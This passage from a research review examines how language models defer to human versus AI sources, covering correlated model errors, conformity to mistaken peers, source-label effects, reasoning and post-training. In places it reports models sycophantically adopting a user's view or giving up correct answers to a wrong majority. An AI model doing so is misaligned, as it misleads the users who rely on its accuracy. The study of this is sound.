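In the example, the model is wrong 10% of the time and the LLM 30%. If their errors are independent, both are right on 63% of questions and both wrong on 3%, which gives the odds of 21 to 1. With a correlation of 0.25, both are right on 66.4% and both wrong on 6.4%. The odds fall to about 10 to 1, and the expert needs to be right 91% of the time instead of 95%, barely more than the 90% required with no LLM. At a correlation of about 0.33, the LLM's agreement would add nothing.

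Gorbett and colleagues measured the correlation only on false claims, so these results are an illustration rather than an estimate for any real pair of models. But the overlap they found is substantial. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

Choosing a model from another developer does not help much. With simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity, the correlation was 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 across families, but the share of false claims that both members of a pair accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a different type of classifier, that share rose slightly.

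*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares models on two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and the other with 71, and finds that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. One pair of models with no publicly known connection gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

Shared errors matter most when a whole group agrees. If nine independent sources are each right 60% of the time, their agreement would outweigh the answer of a model that is right 90% of the time, because their odds multiply to 1.5⁹, or about 38 to 1, against the model's 9 to 1. But Gorbett and colleagues cite a result by Kohli (2026) that a panel of nine leading models provides only about as much information as two independent votes. Two votes at 60% give odds of 2.25 to 1, so the model should keep its answer.

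By this standard, Bajaj and Tiganj's models were right to resist nine LLMs more than nine experts, if human experts' mistakes overlap less than LLMs' do. The models may also have deferred to the experts too little. A model should almost always follow nine independent experts, but on BoolQ the models followed nine mistaken ones only 36.5% of the time. That may be justified, because each BoolQ question comes with a passage that contradicts the mistaken answer.

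A model also has good reason to prefer a human to an equally accurate LLM when its own errors overlap more with the LLM's. Suppose that the model is right 70% of the time and each adviser 80%, and that the LLM's errors have a correlation of 0.25 with the model's while the human's errors are independent. If the human contradicts the model and the LLM supports it, the model's answer is 59% likely to be right. If the LLM contradicts the model and the human supports it, the figure is 66%. If all the errors were independent, both figures would be 70%.

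A model that reasoned this way would move further towards the human without valuing humans as such. The two explanations are therefore harder to separate than they appear in the table, because "human" can itself be a clue about the quality of the evidence. But the effect is small, and it should favour friends as well as experts, whereas Bajaj and Tiganj's models leaned the other way for friends.

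Soffer and colleagues' models also seem to have trusted the wrong source more. They gave more weight to seven agreeing AI assistants than to seven agreeing humans. If AI systems share more mistakes with one another than people do, agreement among the assistants is weaker evidence than agreement among equally accurate humans, so giving it more weight makes sense only if the assistants are much more accurate than ordinary participants.

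### How recent models use evidence about a partner

Source labels are a proxy for how often a source is right. In October 2026, Chu and Huang gave seven models that information directly, in 324 scenarios where the model works with an imperfect partner. The model makes three decisions in each scenario, such as whether to rely on the partner, check its work, help it or do without it. The prompt gives the cost of every action and the chances of success, so the researchers could calculate the best choice at each step.

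In one scenario, the model has to get three jobs done: a small job of type X, one of type Y and a large one of type X. It can delegate each job to the partner for free or pay for a backup that always succeeds. For each type of job, the partner has a 70% chance of being good and is otherwise weak. A good partner succeeds 90% of the time and a weak one 30%.

If the partner succeeds at the first job, the chance that it is good at X rises to 87.5%. A software change then has a 40% chance of resetting the partner's ability at X to an even chance of good or weak. This lowers the chance that the partner is good at X to 72.5%, and it would succeed at the last job 73.5% of the time. Failure at that job costs 12, so delegating has an expected cost of 3.18. The backup costs 3.50, so the model should delegate.

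If the partner fails at the first job, the same steps give an expected cost of 5.88 for delegating, and the model should buy the backup. The result of the Y job should not affect this decision, because ability at Y does not predict ability at X. A model that lost trust in its partner after any failure would wrongly let a failure at Y affect the decision.

Two common mistakes were paying for a test of the partner that wasn't worth its price, and taking a small immediate saving instead of an action that would have taught the model more about its partner:

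| Model | Scenarios with all three decisions optimal | Unnecessary tests bought (of 32) | Chose to learn when it was worthwhile (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 26 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 5 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 13 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 29 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 21 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 14 | 3 |

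GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at every step in 314 of the 324 scenarios. Some of the shortfall for DeepSeek and Qwen is unrelated to trust, because an unreadable reply counted as an error and ended the scenario.

The weaker models usually responded to the evidence, but often with the wrong choice. Chu and Huang also showed each model 36 pairs of histories, most of which differed in how the partner had performed. The best choice changed between the two histories in 31 pairs and stayed the same in five. Every model correctly changed or kept its choice in at least 32 pairs, but some made the best choice for both histories in as few as 29. For example, Gemini and Claude Sonnet bought a more protective contract than they needed after a partner's success, and the most protective one available after a failure.

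Stating the exact probabilities of the partner's abilities did not reliably improve the models' decisions. In 24 of the scenarios, the researchers added these probabilities to the prompt, kept the history the same, and compared the decisions. Claude Haiku corrected six mistakes but made five new ones, and GPT-6 Luna corrected four but made three new ones.

These results show that at least one recent model can weigh a partner's record almost perfectly when the prompt gives the numbers. Chu and Huang did not compare human and AI partners, so the results don't show whether the model would treat a human and an AI with the same record alike. The scenarios could easily be adapted to test this by calling the partner "human" in one run and "an AI system" in another. The stated chances of success, and therefore the best choice, would stay the same, so any consistent difference between the runs would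 be an effect of the label.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

To settle whether models follow humans as such or the source that seems more reliable, an experiment would have to set a human against an AI in every prompt and vary three things independently: whether the human is an expert, whether the AI is an expert, and what the prompt says about their past accuracy. The prompt could give no track records, equal records, a better record for the human, or a better record for the AI. With the four combinations of expertise, that makes 16 versions of each question.

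The prompt should describe the two sources as similarly as possible, for instance as "a human specialist in cardiology" and "an AI specialist in cardiology". It should say that both have "chosen" their answers, and it should not call the AI similar to the model. Each source would come first in half of the trials and be right in half of them. The model would also answer every question alone, ideally with a probability, so that the researchers could calculate when it should defer.

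If models favour humans as such, more than half of their switches should be to the human expert's answer rather than the AI expert's, even when the two have equal records. If models follow the source that seems more reliable, the split should be close to even when the records are equal and shift towards the source with the better record when they are not. If models also switch more often to an expert than to a non-expert with the same record, that would show that the word "expert" itself influences them, as Ravikiran and Vohra's results suggest.

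Even when the human and the AI have equal track records, a model could still defer more to the human because another AI seems likely to share the model's mistakes. A further version of the experiment could test this by stating that the AI's past errors did not overlap with the model's own. If the model still deferred more to the human, reliability would no longer explain the preference.

The experiment would need many prompts because models rarely switch answers. Detecting a 60–40 split between the two sources takes about 200 switches. On BoolQ, about 7% of answers switched with an expert in the prompt, so 200 switches would take roughly 2,800 prompts for each version, or 45,000 for all 16. For comparison, each of Ravikiran and Vohra's four models answered 55,000 prompts.

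## How the preference varies with task, model family, size and reasoning

Even an experiment like that would settle the question only for the tasks and models it used. Existing results vary with the task, the model, and whether the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

### Moral judgments and facts

Bajaj and Tiganj showed models conflicting answers from a human and an LLM on three datasets. Models switched answers most often on ETHICS, which covers moral judgments. When the human was an expert, a smaller share of the switches went to the human's answer than on the factual datasets. When the human was a friend, the share that went to the LLM's answer was largest on ETHICS.

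Models switched to the expert's answer more often on moral questions than on factual ones, but switches to the LLM's answer increased by a larger proportion. Models switched to the expert about 18 times as often as to the LLM on StrategyQA, 10 times as often on BoolQ and 4 times as often on ETHICS.

Lower confidence on the moral questions could explain this, even if the models' trust in each source stayed the same across tasks. The models were generally less accurate on these questions when they answered alone, so they were probably less sure of their answers. For example, if a contradicting expert lowers the log-odds of a model's answer by 3 and a contradicting LLM lowers them by 1, the expert overturns any answer the model held with a probability below about 95%, and the LLM overturns any below about 73%. A model that is nearly certain of most facts has few answers below 73%, so when it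 switches, it almost always switches to the expert's answer. If it is unsure about many moral questions, it switches to the LLM's answer more often on those.

The results for friends don't fit this explanation. If a model is less sure of its answers, it should switch more often in response to both the friend and the LLM, which should bring their totals closer together. Instead, the LLM's lead grew, from about 1.5 times as many switches as the friend on BoolQ to 1.6 times on StrategyQA and 2.6 times on ETHICS. Models seem to give a friend's moral opinion especially little weight. People in the research by Castelo and colleagues showed nearly the reverse pattern, relying less on algorithms when a task seemed subjective.

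Models treat a user's moral opinion differently from a friend's. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, had eight models rate 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale. They then showed each dilemma again with a different rating, which they attributed to the model itself, the user or another AI. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the model now found that rating more likely than its original one:

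| Model | Model's own earlier answer | User's answer | Another AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.0 | 44.1 | 17.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80.2 | 60.8 | 48.8 |
| Phi-4 | 17.6 | 17.6 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 61.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.2 | 10.7 | 7.9 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20.3 | 14.1 | 10.3 |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 40.7 | 12.8 | 13.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.2 | 12.2 | 6.8 |

Seven of the eight models followed the user more often than another AI. Sycophancy could explain this, because the human source was the user. Wang and Koch also showed the models one source at a time, so the user and the AI never disagreed in the same prompt. Still, the result makes it unlikely that moral questions generally lead models to favour AI sources.

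The gap between the user and the other AI was 27 points for GPT-4o, but at most about 5 points for the four newest models (the last four in the table). Among those four, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 has confidence intervals for the two sources that don't overlap. The newest models also followed either source less often, which limits how large the gap can be. Sonnet followed the user 1.8 times as often as it followed the other AI, compared with 1.2 times for DeepSeek, although DeepSeek's gap in points was more than twice as large.

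Wang and Koch also tested whether arguments change models' moral ratings more than their factual answers. In the four models tested on both, an argument for a moral rating two points from the model's own raised that rating's probability by 0.20 to 0.47. On 17 factual questions, similar arguments for wrong answers changed the probability by at most 0.07 in three of the four models. The comparison exaggerates the difference between morals and facts, because the models started near the middle of the scale in those moral cases and could already answer the factual questions correctly.

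### Harder tasks bring more conformity

Soffer and colleagues tested models on nine tasks covering perception, knowledge and problem-solving. Conformity varied more clearly with a task's difficulty than with its category. For each model, the researchers ranked the tasks by how hard they were for the other 11 models. Models tended to conform more on harder tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.48 between difficulty and conformity.

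The perception task is the text version of Asch's line test, with each line shown as a row of equals signs. It looks trivial to a person, but models with up to 4 billion parameters got it right only 48% of the time when answering alone, compared with 70% for those with 7 to 14 billion and 96% for those with 27 billion or more. People in Asch's experiments followed the wrong group in 32% of trials. Five of the 12 models exceeded that rate on this task, and all five had 8 billion parameters or fewer. On the eight knowledge and problem-solving tasks, conformity was at or below 32% in 87 of the 96 model-task combinations.

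Soffer and colleagues scored only questions that the model had answered correctly alone, but on a hard task many of those answers may be guesses. If the smallest models either recognised the right line or guessed at random among the three, a score of 48% would mean that they recognised it 22% of the time and guessed it correctly another 26%. More than half of their correct answers would then be guesses, and a model loses little by giving up a guess when seven peers disagree.

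These figures are for peers without labels. For labelled peers, the researchers average the gap between AI assistants and humans over all nine tasks, so it is unclear whether models favour AI peers more on some tasks than on others.

### Invented facts and the labels "User" and "AI Assistant"

Schuster and colleagues used invented facts so that a model's own knowledge could not influence its choice. In one example, two tables describing Sarah Kim, a fictional small-business owner, differ only in her date of birth, which is 15 October 1986 in one and 14 August 1987 in the other. The model must choose one date, first with no sources named and then with a source named above each table.

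The measure of preference is the change in an answer's probability when the sources appear:

source preference = probability with sources − probability without sources

If naming the sources raises the probability of the 1986 date from 0.50 to 0.62, the model's preference for that date's source is +0.12. The researchers averaged this preference over 7,440 pairs of tables, each shown in both orders. They tested 13 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families.

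With the labels "User" and "AI Assistant", the smaller models tended to choose the assistant's version and the larger ones the user's, but the Gemma models chose the user's version at every size.

This is weaker than deference, because the model has no answer of its own to give up. The labels also match the two roles in a chat. A small model that chooses "AI Assistant" may be favoring the role it plays, and a large model that chooses "User" may be showing sycophancy toward the person giving it instructions. Either choice does not necessarily show how the model would choose between a human colleague and a second chatbot.

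Ten of the 12 models that Soffer and colleagues tested are also among these 13, so comparing the two experiments shows how much labels can matter. On average, the 12 models followed a wrong AI group 5.6 points more often than a wrong human one. The confidence interval for that gap implies a standard deviation of about 3.4 points across models, so probably only a few of the 12 leaned towards humans. But in the 13-model experiment, the three Gemma models that were in both experiments preferred the user to the AI assistant, as did the larger Qwen and Llama models. The same model can therefore favour AI assistants over "human participants" and still favour "User" over "AI Assistant".

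The models agreed much more about other sources. Eleven of the 13 models gave more weight to both governments and newspapers than to either named individuals or social media users. The effect of size on the choice between a user and an assistant is unusual by comparison, and it doesn't match the ratings Bo and colleagues collected in 2024, in which larger models generally favoured human experts less than smaller ones did.

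These prompts forced a choice, so they may exaggerate how much the source influences some models. Schuster and colleagues repeated the comparison of governments, newspapers and individuals with the extra option "Can't be answered", which is the sensible reply to two equally plausible invented dates. Llama 3.1 70B and the three larger Qwen models gave this option an average probability of 40–56%, while the OLMo models gave it about 1% or less. Most models still ranked the sources in the same order.

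### Direct questions and repeated claims

Schuster and colleagues also asked the 13 models directly which of two sources was more credible, for 15 pairs of source types. They compared each stated preference with the one the model showed when given conflicting tables, making 195 comparisons. In 139 of them, the stated preference was in the same direction but stronger. In 38, about one in five, both preferences were significant but in opposite directions.

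Direct questions also made the models look more alike. On a scale where 1 means that all models rank the sources identically, agreement was 0.59 in their behaviour and 0.77 in their replies. The models that stated the opposite of the preference they showed were often those whose behaviour was unusual. For example, only Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B favoured young people's claims over old people's, and both said the opposite when asked. Researchers who only ask models whom they trust could therefore miss differences between the models.

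Repeating a claim can outweigh a model's preference for another source. All 13 models normally gave more weight to a government record than to a social media post. When the post's table appeared twice under the same user's name, all of them preferred the post, with an average shift of 30 percentage points. The shift was 34 points when the two copies came from different users. But when the researchers listed both users above a single table, the shift was 6 points, and the models still preferred the government record.

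The models therefore responded mainly to seeing the text again, and much less to learning that a second person agreed. Repetition may also explain some of the conformity in Soffer and colleagues' group experiment, where the prompts list the wrong letter seven times, once for each peer. Bajaj and Tiganj's prompts state only once that nine experts all answered NO. Repetition can't explain the gap between AI and human peers in Soffer and colleagues' experiment, because the letter appears equally often under both labels.

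### Differences among Bajaj and Tiganj's four models

Bajaj and Tiganj plot the direction of switches for each model separately, but the numbers are small. Each model answered 600 prompts per dataset and human label, and most replies matched the baseline. The table divides the pooled switches evenly among the four models, then estimates how far apart two models' shares of switches to the human would have to be for the difference to reach significance:

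| Dataset | Human label | Average switches per model | Difference needed between two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Expert | 43 | about 12 points |
| StrategyQA | Expert | 43 | about 10 points |
| ETHICS | Expert | 76 | about 12 points |
| BoolQ | Friend | 24 | about 27 points |
| StrategyQA | Friend | 24 | about 28 points |
| ETHICS | Friend | 57 | about 16 points |

The friend results for BoolQ and StrategyQA are too sparse to rank the models. If one model followed the friend in 30% of its switches and another in 50%, the difference could easily be chance. With the expert label, a difference must reach 10 to 12 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and the pooled shares are already above 80%, which leaves little room for any model to have a higher share. The difference must be even larger for a model that switches less than average.

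The pooled counts show that the preference for experts was not confined to one or two models, assuming each model switched a typical number of times. On StrategyQA, only nine of the 170 switches went to the LLM. Even if one model with an average number of switches made all nine, 79% of its switches would still have gone to the expert. On BoolQ, 15 switches went to the LLM, and the same calculation gives 65%. On ETHICS, 57 switches went to the LLM, enough for one model to have leaned towards it while the others followed the expert.

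### Larger models and a lone dissenter

Larger models in Soffer and colleagues' experiment were much more accurate on their own, with a rank correlation of 0.95 between size and accuracy. They also tended to conform less, but this correlation was weaker (−0.47) and not significant with only 12 models. The researchers think size matters mainly because larger models solve more of the tasks.

They also varied how many of the seven unlabelled peers gave the correct answer. The table shows how often models still followed the wrong answer, averaged over eight of the tasks:

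| Correct peers | Up to 4 billion parameters (2 models) | 7–14 billion (6 models) | 27 billion or more (4 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.8% | 10.4% | 7.1% |
| 1 | 29.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 25.2% | 11.5% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 15.2% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 3.5% | 2.9% | 0.3% |

The largest models improved with each additional correct peer. Smaller models hardly improved until correct peers were nearly as numerous as incorrect ones, so they seemed to follow the majority. If labelled peers have a similar effect, a person who correctly disagrees with several AI systems is more likely to persuade a large model than a small one.

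Soffer and colleagues do not treat model family as a separate factor, because they had too few models of similar size from different families. Their results suggest that family matters among the smallest models. Llama 3.2 3B followed the unlabelled group in 40.8% of trials, while Gemma 3 4B, the closest model in size, did so in no more than 16.9%. This is only one pair of models, though, and the two may also differ in training.

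Wang and Koch report a similar contrast between stronger and weaker models. When three peers all opposed a model's moral view, the weaker models abandoned it in 91.5% of trials and the stronger ones in 41.5%. However, they tested only two weaker models and say that capability and release date are hard to separate in their sample.

### Reasoning before answering

When Soffer and colleagues asked the same 12 models to explain their reasoning before answering, conformity to a wrong group without labels fell from 13.3% to 6.7%. It was 8.1% for groups of AI assistants and 7.4% for groups of humans, and neither rate differed significantly from 6.7%. The gap between the model's own group and the other group narrowed for every kind of label:

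| Labels | Gap without reasoning | Gap with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistants or humans | 5.6 points | 0.8 points |
| Own colour or the other colour | 12.2 points | 3.2 points |
| Own model family or GPT | 9.5 points | 3.3 points |

Part of this narrowing is expected, because models that conform half as often should show smaller gaps. If the gap between AI and human peers had also halved, it would be 2.8 points. With reasoning, the gap's confidence interval runs from −0.5 to 2.1, so reasoning reduced the effect of the "AI" and "human" labels more than it reduced conformity in general. The gaps for colours and families remained significant.

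Reasoning also reversed the effect of having one correct human among six mistaken AI assistants. The human had raised conformity without reasoning, but lowered it from 8.1% to 6.9% with reasoning. A correct AI assistant in the human's place lowered it to 6.7%, so whether the dissenter was labeled human or AI made almost no difference.

These results probably overstate the benefit of reasoning in ordinary use, because the group in this experiment is always wrong. Soffer and colleagues cite Qu and colleagues (2026), who found that reasoning also made models less likely to accept a correct consensus. They add that the written reasoning often leaves out the cue that influenced the answer, so a label could affect a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning.

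The models in this experiment reasoned because they were prompted to. Many newer systems reason by default, so their preference for AI peers may already be weaker than the main result suggests. The effect of reasoning on the preference for human experts is less clear, because Bajaj and Tiganj did not ask models to explain their answers to the yes/no prompts.

### Users and documents before and after training

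*How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared models before and after post-training. It tested 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families on common-sense questions and school mathematics. The prompt could include a claim from the user, a claim from a document, or both, and each claim was either right or wrong.

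The results show whether post-training can change how much weight a model gives to different sources. They don't measure the choice between a human adviser and an AI one, because the sources in this test are the user and a document.

For each source, the researchers estimated an odds ratio, the factor by which a correct claim multiplies the odds that the model answers correctly. They then compared the two:

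reliance ratio = odds ratio for the user ÷ odds ratio for the document

A ratio below 1 means the document has more influence than the user. Post-training lowered the average ratio from 1.19 to 0.85 in the Llama family and from 0.95 to 0.84 in the Qwen3 family. The Llama models therefore went from relying more on the user to relying more on the document, which the Qwen3 models already did before post-training.

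The models were poor at rejecting wrong claims from either source. On average, they kept a correct answer 41% of the time when the user contradicted it and 31% when a document did. When their own answer was wrong, they accepted a correct claim from the user 87% of the time and one from a document 90% of the time.

Qwen3 can answer with or without reasoning first, and its average reliance ratio was 0.80 with reasoning and 0.89 without. The results for the version with 8 billion parameters suggest that the effect depends on whether reasoning helps with the task:

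| Task | Reasoning | Accuracy alone | Odds ratio, user | Odds ratio, document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | No | 50% | 15.6 | 16.0 |
| Mathematics | Yes | 95% | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Common sense | No | 82% | 15.9 | 17.1 |
| Common sense | Yes | 84% | 11.4 | 22.5 |

On mathematics questions, the model could work out most answers by reasoning, and both the user and the document lost most of their influence. On common-sense questions, reasoning barely improved accuracy, and the document gained influence while the user lost it. Reasoning may remove a preference between sources only on questions the model can solve by itself. On other questions, it lets the model consider who made a claim, which could strengthen the preference.

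### Possible causes in training

Bajaj and Tiganj suspect that post-training encourages deference. Li and colleagues' comparison is the closest test of this idea, and it found that the user's influence fell relative to the document's after post-training. This counts against a simple version of the idea, in which training on human feedback makes models defer to people in general.

The result fits better with the idea that post-training teaches models to respect authority. Li and colleagues suggest that post-training may lead models to favour authoritative sources, and a domain expert is more like a document in this respect than a friend is. One could test this directly by running Bajaj and Tiganj's prompts on the same model before and after post-training. This is practical, because Li and colleagues have already read the probabilities of the answer letters from both versions of the Llama and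 Qwen3 models.

A second possible cause is the text that models learn from before post-training. People usually defer to experts, including in their writing, and a model could pick up the habit by learning to predict that writing. Soffer and colleagues make a similar argument about trust in one's own group, citing a finding by Hu and colleagues (2025) that models without post-training already express solidarity with their own group and hostility towards others. That finding supports their explanation for group loyalty, but it doesn't show where the preference between humans and AI systems comes from. Testing that would require training otherwise identical models on texts that treat experts or AI differently.

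Newer models rated algorithms more favourably than older ones did, and Bo and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: changing public opinion, better reasoning, and training to use software tools. They tested none of these, and they can't separate the first two because the newer models differ from the older ones in both respects.

In some experiments, further training changed how models weigh sources. Li and colleagues made models better at telling helpful claims from harmful ones by training them on examples with different combinations of sources. Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B to ignore repetition and added an instruction to consider credibility. Together, the training and the instruction cut the effect of repeating a social media claim that conflicted with a government record from 33 points to 7.

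Such results show that training can change these habits, but they don't show how the habits arose. Schuster and colleagues' training examples named only newspapers and individuals, yet the improvement carried over to governments and social media users. Training on one kind of source can therefore change how a model treats others, so a developer could alter the balance between human and AI sources without including either label in the training data.
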